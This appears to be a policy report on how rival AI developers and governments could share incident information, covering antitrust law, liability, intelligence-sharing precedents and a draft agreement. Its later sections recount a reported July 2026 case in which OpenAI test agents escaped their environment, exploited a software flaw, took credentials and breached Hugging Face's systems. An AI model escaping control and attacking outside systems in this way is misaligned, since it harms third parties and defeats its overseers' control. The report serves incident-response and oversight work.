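American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive, but they judge most exchanges of information case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is probably lawful, but agreeing to delay new models is much riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit output.

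Good intentions may not be much of a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

Antitrust uncertainty itself discourages sharing, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Researchers who find a flaw need to contact another company quickly, but whether that contact is legal can depend on details that lawyers take a long time to review. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew general guidelines on collaboration that had given companies some reassurance. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

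This testimony is the best evidence that antitrust law limits the exchange. But the people who wrote the article are not neutral, because they helped develop the bill they recommend. They also acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may explain some of the silence.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

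On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Supporting the same idea in public does not by itself prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence, which they may look for in the companies' private messages. That possibility gives lawyers a reason to keep any exchange between the companies narrow, even if the suit fails.

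Altman's position has some support. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that month that the company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Amodei and Altman may both be right, because sharing test methods is legally much safer than agreeing on release dates.

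The Trump administration has sent mixed signals. It dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", an effort to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Yet the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

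### Guidance or an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. The question was about slowing or coordinating releases, so the experts might not oppose an exemption that covers only warnings about jailbreaks or escaped agents.

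Guidance's main weakness is that it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that antitrust risk adds 3 to the usual cost of 4 for sending a report, and that 2 of the 3 comes from private lawsuits. Guidance that removes the risk of a federal case lowers the cost from 7 to 6 and the threshold for *w* from 0.7 to 0.6. An exemption that removes all the antitrust risk lowers the cost to 4 and the threshold to 0.4.

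U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced such an exemption in July, and two House members led a matching effort. The Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect exchanges about six kinds of risk. One is the potential for AI to greatly reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down. A report about an escaped agent would probably qualify without proof of harm, unlike a report under California's law.

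The bill's conditions resemble those of an intelligence pact. Companies must exchange the information in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes, and a company claiming the exemption in court must prove that it did so. A recipient is protected only if it uses the information for those purposes and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. The bill also excludes exchanges of price or cost information.

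The bill would also cover agreements to delay a model if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. The attorney general could still ask a court to block such an agreement by showing that the delay would probably increase the overall risk. This part of the bill is more likely to provoke opposition, and Congress could pass the information-sharing part without it.

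Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By early December no such exemption seemed to have become law.

### Liability, investors and trade secrets

A company that feels safe from antitrust law may still fear being sued by the victims of an incident. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and expected companies to contribute to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that they mostly have not because a frank account of what went wrong is useful to engineers, but plaintiffs may be able to obtain it and use it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

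McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it could also reduce sharing, because communications with lawyers are often protected from disclosure in court, and sending them to a competitor can end that protection. A report containing only the flaw and the fix would avoid some of that risk, though engineers learn more from a full account of how the failure happened.

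Securities rules also complicate sharing, because Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are publicly traded. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. If the company warns the Forum first, employees of five competitors may know something that could move its share price, and they must not trade on it. The warning could also become evidence that the company recognised the incident's importance earlier than it told investors. These rules allow a prompt warning but give lawyers another reason to delay it.

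Trade secrets are easier to protect. A company can lose legal protection for a secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it, but requiring a confidentiality agreement before sharing it normally counts as a reasonable step. The harder problem is that engineers cannot forget what they have read. If a report describes how a training method produced a dangerous ability, the recipient may avoid the method or learn that it works. It would then be very difficult to show which of the recipient's later improvements came from the report.

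### The cybersecurity model

Companies in other industries have faced these problems for decades. Since the late 1990s, American banks, electricity companies and others have set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). When a bank notices an attack, it can send the details to its industry's centre, which removes the bank's name and warns the other members. So members need to trust the centre more than they trust each other.

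This anonymity would be much weaker in the Forum. If a report concerns one of six companies, each of the other five can rule itself out, and the model's behaviour may identify the developer. Adding members would help, as would letting an independent body collect several reports and publish only the common cause.

Cybersecurity teams also have a simple way to control onward sharing. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender labels each message with a colour.

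| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it directly |
| Amber | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients; "amber+strict" excludes the clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The third-party rule requires a recipient to ask permission each time it wants to pass information on, whereas the coloured labels give permission in advance, which saves hours during an attack. The labels aren't legally binding, so a sender that wants to enforce them also needs a contract. An AI company could mark an alert green so that cloud providers and model hosts could act on it, and use red for the explanation of how its safeguards failed.

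The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical details of cyber threats and defences without breaking antitrust law, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. Antitrust fears had discouraged companies from sharing warnings about hackers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle, but their statement could not rule out private lawsuits, so Congress passed the Act 20 months later.

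The Act already covers part of what AI companies need to share. The addresses and stolen passwords that an escaped agent used are ordinary cyber threat information, so the Act would probably protect a developer that sent them to a victim or a competitor. It is much less likely to cover an explanation of why the model tried to escape, or a test result about biological weapons.

| Risk to a company that shares | Agency guidance | The bill of July 2026 | The 2015 Act |
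|---|---|---|---|
| Federal antitrust case | Less likely | Mostly excluded, if the companies meet its conditions | Excluded for covered cyber information |
| Private antitrust suit | Still possible | Excluded on the same conditions | Excluded for covered cyber information |
| Injury suit that uses the report as evidence | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
| Claim that the company told investors too late | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |

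Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether Congress has renewed it since. ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal was stuck in June, partly because of political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A draft House bill on AI would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. Repeated short extensions leave companies unsure how long the protection will last, which is the same problem that the one-year term creates in the pact between Japan and South Korea.

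### What became of the AI centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to establish an ISAC for AI, but none appears to have opened. In June 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) listed channels that Congress could build on, including the Forum's agreement, developers' links with CAISI and the existing industry centres, but no AI centre. It recommended strengthening these channels instead of building new institutions, which would be slower.

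Meserole has a stake in this advice as the head of one of those channels, but has a point about speed. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important AI security priority. They wanted dedicated systems connecting AI developers, other industries and government, which the Forum's members-only agreement does not provide.

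Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set rules for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Nobody has explained how the new body would punish a company that hid an incident.

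### Companies outside the exchange

SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any startup or smaller developer, according to Just Security. As of February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. Until it does, a small company may have to discover on its own a jailbreak that six competitors have already blocked.

Smaller companies also worry about who writes the rules. In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The planned standards authority may add to that suspicion, because 李 reports that it is not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round. One answer would be to give any developer the warnings it needs to protect its users, even if it has not joined the standards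 body.

Chinese developers are further outside these exchanges. The Forum's members discuss them partly as a threat, because of distillation, and the July 2026 bill lists theft or copying of models by China among the risks it covers. American companies are also unsure what export controls allow them to share, and Meserole has asked for guidance. Still, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate its breach, so a flaw in a Chinese product can affect an American company.

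Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a practical problem for every exchange because developers cannot change the copies people already have. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a reported jailbreak the same day, but an open-weight developer can fix only the next version. Users can also remove the safeguards with a little extra training. Excluding open-weight developers would be too simple a response, since Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published such models.

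These developers may have the greatest need for early warnings about dangerous capabilities. According to Just Security, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months in 2025. If a Forum member finds that its unreleased model can break into a common kind of industrial system, a model that anyone can download may be able to do the same within months. A warning is most useful if that model's developer receives it before releasing the model. A short notice could name the capability and a way to test for it without explaining how the member's model acquired it. Such a notice could go to open-weight developers in China as well as the United States.

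## What the cases have in common, and which features suit AI incident information

The members of the Frontier Model Forum want warnings from companies they compete with, so they are in much the same position as Japan and South Korea. The table compares how each set of partners has dealt with that problem.

| Case | Distrust | Backlash at home | Suspension | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea | Over colonial history and trade | Sank the 2012 signing and encouraged the 2019 notice | Seoul suspended its notice, not the exchange | Similar contributions, about once a month |
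| United States and New Zealand | Over nuclear-armed ships | Support for the ban; little public knowledge of the intelligence ties | Partial cut by Washington | Unequal; New Zealand supplied staff and coverage |
| Germany and the NSA | Over search terms that broke agreed limits | Parliamentary inquiry and court cases | The BND stopped using one type of search term | Intercepted traffic in return for equipment and technology |
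| United States and Ukraine | Over peace talks and refinery strikes | Not a main cause | Six-day pause in 2025; disputed interruption in 2026 | Very unequal |
| Britain, the Netherlands and Colombia towards the United States | Over unlawful use of shared intelligence | Worry inside governments more than public protest | Mostly by subject or case by case | Each still wanted American help |
| US warnings to Russia and Iran | Almost complete | Little | None; each warning stood alone | None required |
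| British and American AI institutes | Over leaks, regulation and early access | Little | Washington held up British testing for some weeks | Testing skill in return for access to models |
| United States and China on AI | Over motives and military use | Not yet tested | No published rule | Mutual alerts planned |
| Rival AI companies | Over trade secrets and market share | "Cartel" accusations and a lawsuit | No published rule | Expected, but no published figures |

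Most of the interruptions arose from disputes unrelated to careless handling of secrets. Seoul was angry about trade, and Washington about nuclear ships and later about refineries. Better safes and clearances would not have prevented those disputes. The exceptions are Bad Aibling and the Caribbean boat strikes, where one partner objected to how the other used the exchange but could not see that use for itself.

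None of the published agreements sets out how to suspend an exchange, so governments improvised, usually by stopping only part of it. The March 2025 pause was much broader, but Washington wanted a quick concession from Kyiv and had little to lose by cutting off a lot of intelligence at once.

The public tended to react worst when it learned of an exchange late, as in Germany and in South Korea in 2012. Publishing the terms has a drawback too, as the yearly arguments over South Korea's pact showed. Partners rarely gave back the same kind of information they received. AI companies could copy this by letting a small developer offer staff time or test data in return for warnings.

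These cases became public largely because something went wrong, so they don't show how often such exchanges succeed. They are better evidence of what breaks an exchange and what keeps part of it going.

### How incident reports differ from intelligence

Intelligence services mostly share information about third parties, such as North Korea or the Islamic State, whereas a developer that reports an escaped agent is describing its own failure. With the first section's values (*b* = 10, *d* = 1, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 30), the cost *c* = *d* + *qL* was 4 and the threshold for sharing, *c*/*b*, was 0.4. If a leak would also bring lawsuits and drive away customers, *L* might be 80, which would raise the cost of a report to 9 and the threshold to 0.9. Legal protection that halved the loss to 40 would lower the threshold to 0.5.

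The sender may risk punishment by the recipient as well as a leak. If *L* is 80 and the recipient is a regulator, an expected fine of just 1 raises the cost to 10, and sharing is no longer worthwhile. Alabama opened an investigation after the disclosures of summer 2026, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

Other industries have the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries. It finds that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey it cites, 72% of physicians said they would report more if courts could not obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they said they would, but their answer fits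 how AI companies have treated public incident databases.

The protection should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. A victim could still sue over a breach and demand the developer's logs, but could not use the report as an admission of fault.

Another difference is who owns the information. The NSA can promise GCHQ its own intercepts, but the US government cannot promise Beijing a prompt alert about an escape that an American company hasn't reported. Ownership may also be divided, as in July 2026, when OpenAI held its agents' records and Hugging Face held the logs of the attack, so a full account needed the consent of both. Any agreement between governments therefore also depends on promises from companies.

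Intelligence usually loses value as more people read it, but a software fix becomes more valuable as more people receive it. OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog software that many other organisations run on their own servers. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes how the company released a fix for everyone. It protected its cloud customers itself, but customers who ran their own copies had to install the new version. When attackers exploited a different flaw in the same software a month later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned users in a public notice, *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). A rule requiring the sender's consent for each new reader could not work at that scale.

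An incident report can also reveal what a model can do and the resources it used to do it. According to JFrog, the chain of events behind the breach took 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the specialised chips that run AI models). A competitor could use that figure to judge how much computing power such behaviour requires. OpenAI presented its reconstruction of the breach at a security conference in early August, so it may not have considered such details very sensitive. A developer further ahead of its competitors might be less open.

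AI incident information often needs to stay secret for less time than intelligence does, though. An agent inside a foreign ministry may need protection for decades, but a software flaw is much less sensitive once most users have fixed it. Many restrictions on an incident report can therefore have an end date.

### Which features carry over

| Feature | Allied governments | Rival governments | Rival companies |
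|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party rule | Needs change: allow warnings to anyone at risk | Needs change: same exception, no wider circulation | Needs change: give permission in advance |
| Use limits | Carry over, once the partners settle what regulators may do | Need change: keep only promises whose breach would show | Carry over, with a contract |
| Matched markings | Carry over for classified reports | Fail: classification keeps alerts from engineers | Need change: use colour labels |
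| Trusted third party | Carries over for collecting many countries' reports | Needs change: later reviews only | Carries over, though anonymity is weak |
| Notice periods | Carry over | Carry over, but protect little | Need change: alerts only during the notice |
| Topic-specific suspension | Carries over | Carries over, with alerts exempt | Carries over, with alerts exempt |
| Oversight access | Carries over, with named bodies | Needs change: each side uses its own overseers | Needs change: use an outside auditor |
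| Sharing by default | Needs change: methods and lessons only | Fails, except for alerts | Needs change: alerts and repaired flaws only |

**Third-party rule.** An alert about an attack on a power company is useless if the government that receives it cannot tell the company. Even rival governments therefore need standing permission to pass on details a victim can act on, such as addresses and stolen passwords. The third-party rule can still cover everything else. California's SB 53 offers allies a looser model. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it only requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they pass on a report. Companies can use the Traffic Light Protocol's coloured labels to show how widely information may be shared.

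**Use limits.** Limits on how a recipient uses shared information are only as effective as the sender's ability to detect breaches. Companies can write limits into a contract and sue over a breach, although proving misuse would be difficult. Allies can question each other about how information was used, but they must decide beforehand whether a regulator may act on a shared test result. The United States and China cannot inspect each other's files, so they should make only promises that are hard to break secretly, such as not quoting an alert in a sanctions announcement.

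Allies already have tables that match their classification levels, and can use them for reports on unreleased models. Classifying an urgent alert at any level is a handicap, because the engineers who must act on it may lack security clearance. American and Chinese officials would do better to keep alerts unclassified and attach a short handling instruction.

**Trusted third party.** The United States could relay reports between Japan and South Korea because it was allied to both. No state has that position between the United States and China. A neutral country might host a review of a closed incident, but sending an alert through it would slow the alert down. Companies have more to gain from an independent office, although with only six of them it could not offer much anonymity.

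**Notice periods.** A 90-day notice period helped save the Japanese–Korean pact, and allied governments could copy the rule unchanged. It does less for rivals, who can stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. China, for example, has repeatedly cancelled military talks while remaining in the underlying agreements. Between companies, a long notice period would let a departing member collect competitors' reports while planning to send none. The simplest remedy is to limit the departing company to sending and receiving alerts until it leaves.

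**Topic-specific suspension** transfers best to AI incident sharing because it lets a party stop the sharing that troubles it and keep the rest. Anthropic took this approach when it cut off part of OpenAI's access to Claude. All three groups should exempt alerts about immediate danger from suspension.

**Oversight access.** Allied governments can include a clause naming the overseers in advance, as the German case suggested. Washington and Beijing would not admit each other's inspectors, but each can let its own inspectors read what it sends and receives. Companies don't answer to a parliament, so an outside auditor could check that they handle reports properly. Antitrust officials could read the same records to check that safety discussions haven't extended to prices or release dates. This would also answer accusations of a cartel better than the companies' own assurances.

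**Sharing by default** worked in the 1946 British–American signals intelligence agreement because each agency owned its product and gained a great deal from the other's. Government AI institutes own their testing methods and can share them freely, but developers partly control the results of tests on unreleased models. A good default for companies is to share alerts and information about flaws that have already been fixed. When they withhold information about a dangerous capability, they could at least disclose that they are doing so, as the 1946 agreement required when an agency withheld information about its methods.

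### The objection from safety engineering

Safety engineers could object that even this modified version is too secretive. An industry learns from accidents when everyone who might repeat a mistake hears about it, and an exchange among a few parties excludes most of them. The Hugging Face breach supports this objection, because a public statement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta also disclosed a similar escape within days.

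Aviation is the usual model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines, but it handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to the space agency NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and regularly sends findings about hazards back to the industry. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of near misses.

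Much of the value of exchanging incident information comes from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are at all similar, two parties that tell each other only about serious breaches will miss most of what they could learn.

Nuclear operators, by contrast, share a lot of information within a closed group. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Ten years later, after Chernobyl, operators worldwide formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members tell each other about events at their plants and send engineers to review one another's work, but they keep most of the findings among themselves. An accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them, so each operator has a reason to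 help the others. AI developers have the same reason, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, which French and Japanese nuclear operators rarely do.

Besides the operators' group, the nuclear industry relies on separate International Atomic Energy Agency reporting systems for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's study. AI might similarly need one channel for developers and another for the hospitals, banks and schools that use their products.

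A reporting system that works in one industry may attract few participants in another. American rail regulators set up a confidential system modelled on aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete intensely, have almost no unions to help run such a programme, and sell products that can cause harm in many industries. Close cooperation with a regulator could also give the companies too much influence over the rules.

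The systems also differ in who sends the reports. Aviation's takes them from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, whereas most proposals for AI rely on the company. Under a system like aviation's, an engineer who saw an AI agent escape could report it to a neutral office even if the employer preferred to wait. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI's new rules let any employee flag a case and appeal to senior leadership if overruled, but both steps stay inside the company.

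The objection is right about the lessons, but it doesn't apply to the first hours. On the first day, a victim needs addresses and passwords, and a wide audience would include attackers who could exploit the unrepaired flaw. A few weeks later, the flaw is fixed and the explanation is ready, so publishing is much less risky. An exchange can therefore start with a restricted alert and later send everyone a sanitised report. Wei and Heim suggest that a phased mandate like this may suit severe AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena proposed a similar short first notice.

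The public report has a higher cost than the alert. An alert that leaves out the model and the cause might have *L* = 10, so with *d* = 1 and *q* = 0.1 its cost is 2 and the threshold is 0.2. The public report takes more work, say *d* = 3, and *q* is 1 because everyone can read it. Even if repairs and editing reduce *L* to 5, the cost is 8 and the threshold is 0.8. Companies would send the alert fairly willingly but be tempted to skip the report, so the second stage needs a fixed deadline and somebody other than the sender to enforce it.

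OpenAI's rules provide for no such person, so the company alone decides which publication schedule each case follows. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six reports of unexpected model behaviour. Fried and Sabin write that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer, and security or legal duties can delay the details. The deadlines are short, but loosest for incidents that affect outsiders.

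A learning system should not replace legal duties either. Wei and Heim report that laws requiring companies to tell state attorneys general about data breaches reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. They also find that few systems succeed at both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer much information. It is better to run the confidential exchange separately from mandatory reporting, and to let investigators gather their own evidence.

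### A draft agreement

In September 2026 three state lawmakers asked the leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The draft below could be the information-sharing part of that pact. Its parties would be frontier developers, companies that host models, and the American and British AI institutes. An independent secretariat that neither regulates the parties nor sells AI would run the exchange. Washington and Beijing could use the same alert form without joining the rest of the arrangement. The time limits are suggestions.

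1. **Trigger.** A party sends an alert when its AI system gets past a control and may have reached someone else's systems, or when an unidentified AI agent attacks the party. Nobody has to prove harm. An escape that reaches nobody is a near miss, and the party reports it to the secretariat within three days.
2. **Speed.** The alert goes to anyone at risk and to the secretariat within four hours of credible evidence, marked as preliminary. Each recipient acknowledges it within two hours. The secretariat tests the line every day.
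3. **Use.** Recipients may use reports only to protect systems, search for related incidents and improve safety.
4. **Onward sharing.** Recipients may give defensive details to anyone at risk without asking. Colour labels govern everything else.
5. **Flaws.** The party that finds a software flaw tells its maker at once, and the other parties once a repair exists or attackers begin to use the flaw.
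6. **Evidence.** Parties keep the relevant logs and messages, even when they must delete them from a live system.
7. **Wider report.** The developer gives the secretariat a sanitised report within 45 days of linking its system to the incident. The secretariat publishes it, and may hold back a dangerous detail but not the whole report.
8. **Oversight.** A named auditor may read everything, and publishes yearly counts of reports sent by each party.
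9. **Suspension.** A party may suspend a topic with one day's written notice and a reason. It may not suspend alerts, and its duties in open cases continue. A suspension lapses after 30 days unless the party renews it.
10. **Leaving.** A party gives 90 days' notice and exchanges only alerts during that time. Everything it has received stays protected afterwards.

The trigger must be specific because companies exploit vague ones. Wei and Heim describe carmakers who avoided handing over documents by denying that known defects concerned safety. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, companies did not report thefts in which the thief also took the key. The EU's rules on computer failures at banks are a better guide. Gomez and colleagues point out that these rules use measurable limits, such as an outage of more than 24 hours, and combine incidents that share a root cause.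 The secretariat could do the same with near misses.

Marking the alert as preliminary also has a legal purpose. The Next Web reports that the European Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information. An early alert is always incomplete, so the Commission would need to agree not to treat gaps left in good faith as an offence. A contract cannot stop private lawsuits, so legal protection for reports has to come from legislation.

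A single form would serve both stages. Many of the fields for the wider report cover questions that Arnold and Llerena collected after the breach.

| Field | First alert | Wider report |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and times | Named contact; times of the activity | Dates of detection, containment and each warning |
| Events | Addresses, systems entered, fingerprints of stolen passwords and keys | Sequence of events, without working attack commands |
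| Cause | "Unknown", or a suspicion marked as one | Task, incentives, test environment and disabled safeguards |
| Model | Not required | Whether it was public; how its safeguards differed from the public version's |
| Other victims | Anyone who may be at risk now | Number, and the delay before each warning |
| Earlier signs | Not required | Similar events the developer had already seen |
| Status | Whether the activity has stopped | Repairs, conditions for restarting tests, remaining doubts |

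A fingerprint here is a code calculated from a password or key. A company that already holds that password or key can recognise the code, but the code doesn't reveal the original to anyone else.

### The draft applied to July 2026

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from OpenAI's conference presentation and shows that two companies were talking to each other without realising they were dealing with the same incident.

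| Date | What happened | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Agents' activity caused an outage on an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI reported the flaw to its maker and deleted the agents' messages | A near-miss notice by 7 July; copies of the messages |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face found and contained an attack by an unknown agent, then disclosed it | An alert within four hours of confirming the attack, with fingerprints of the stolen passwords and keys |
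| 16 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected it | A check of the fingerprints against OpenAI's logs |
| 19 July | OpenAI traced an attack on its own systems and began revoking stolen credentials | An alert to Hugging Face that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials, learned that it already had, and made the connection | One shared case; a warning to each further victim as OpenAI found it |
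| By 27 July | JFrog released a fix | Details of the flaw to all parties |
| 3 September | OpenAI had already published its full report | Deadline for the wider report |

The near-miss notice might have helped the most. Other developers could have searched their logs in early July, and OpenAI would have had to explain to outsiders why its agents were attacking an internal server. It might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI knew about the outage and the agents still found another way out.

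The fingerprints could have saved several days, but only if OpenAI could search its agents' records quickly. OpenAI did not suspect its own tests on 16 July, so the draft should require every developer that runs hacking tests to check alerts against its logs, even if it doesn't think it is involved.

The public eventually got a thorough account. OpenAI's first statement did not identify the vulnerable software, as The Record noted. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered OpenAI's own report on 26 August, 37 days after the company made the connection. OpenAI's report included sections on the earlier warning signs, its response and its plans for safer testing, which cover much of what the draft's second form would ask for. OpenAI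 would have met the 45-day deadline, and the draft would mainly have helped in the first two weeks.

Suppose OpenAI had suspended its participation on 24 July. That day, Fortune reported that AI executives wanted more details about the hack, while OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. OpenAI's lawyers might have warned that copies of its explanations held by competitors could end up in court.

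Under clause 9, OpenAI names the topics it is suspending, in this case new near misses and evaluation results, and stops sharing information about them on 25 July. Its competitors may withhold information about the same topics from OpenAI, but must still send it alerts. Everything Hugging Face has shared stays protected, and it can still use the information it received from OpenAI to repair its systems.

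OpenAI's duties in the open case don't change. It must keep answering Hugging Face's questions about any continuing danger, and the wider report is still due on 3 September. The suspension lapses on 24 August unless OpenAI renews it in writing, so the parties would avoid the years of uncertainty about their position that South Korea and Japan went through.

If OpenAI missed the September deadline, the secretariat would publish what it could from the alerts and Hugging Face's records, and state that OpenAI's account of the incident was missing. OpenAI might also stop warning the owners of the other accounts its agents had used. The secretariat could then contact only the owners OpenAI had already named in an alert.
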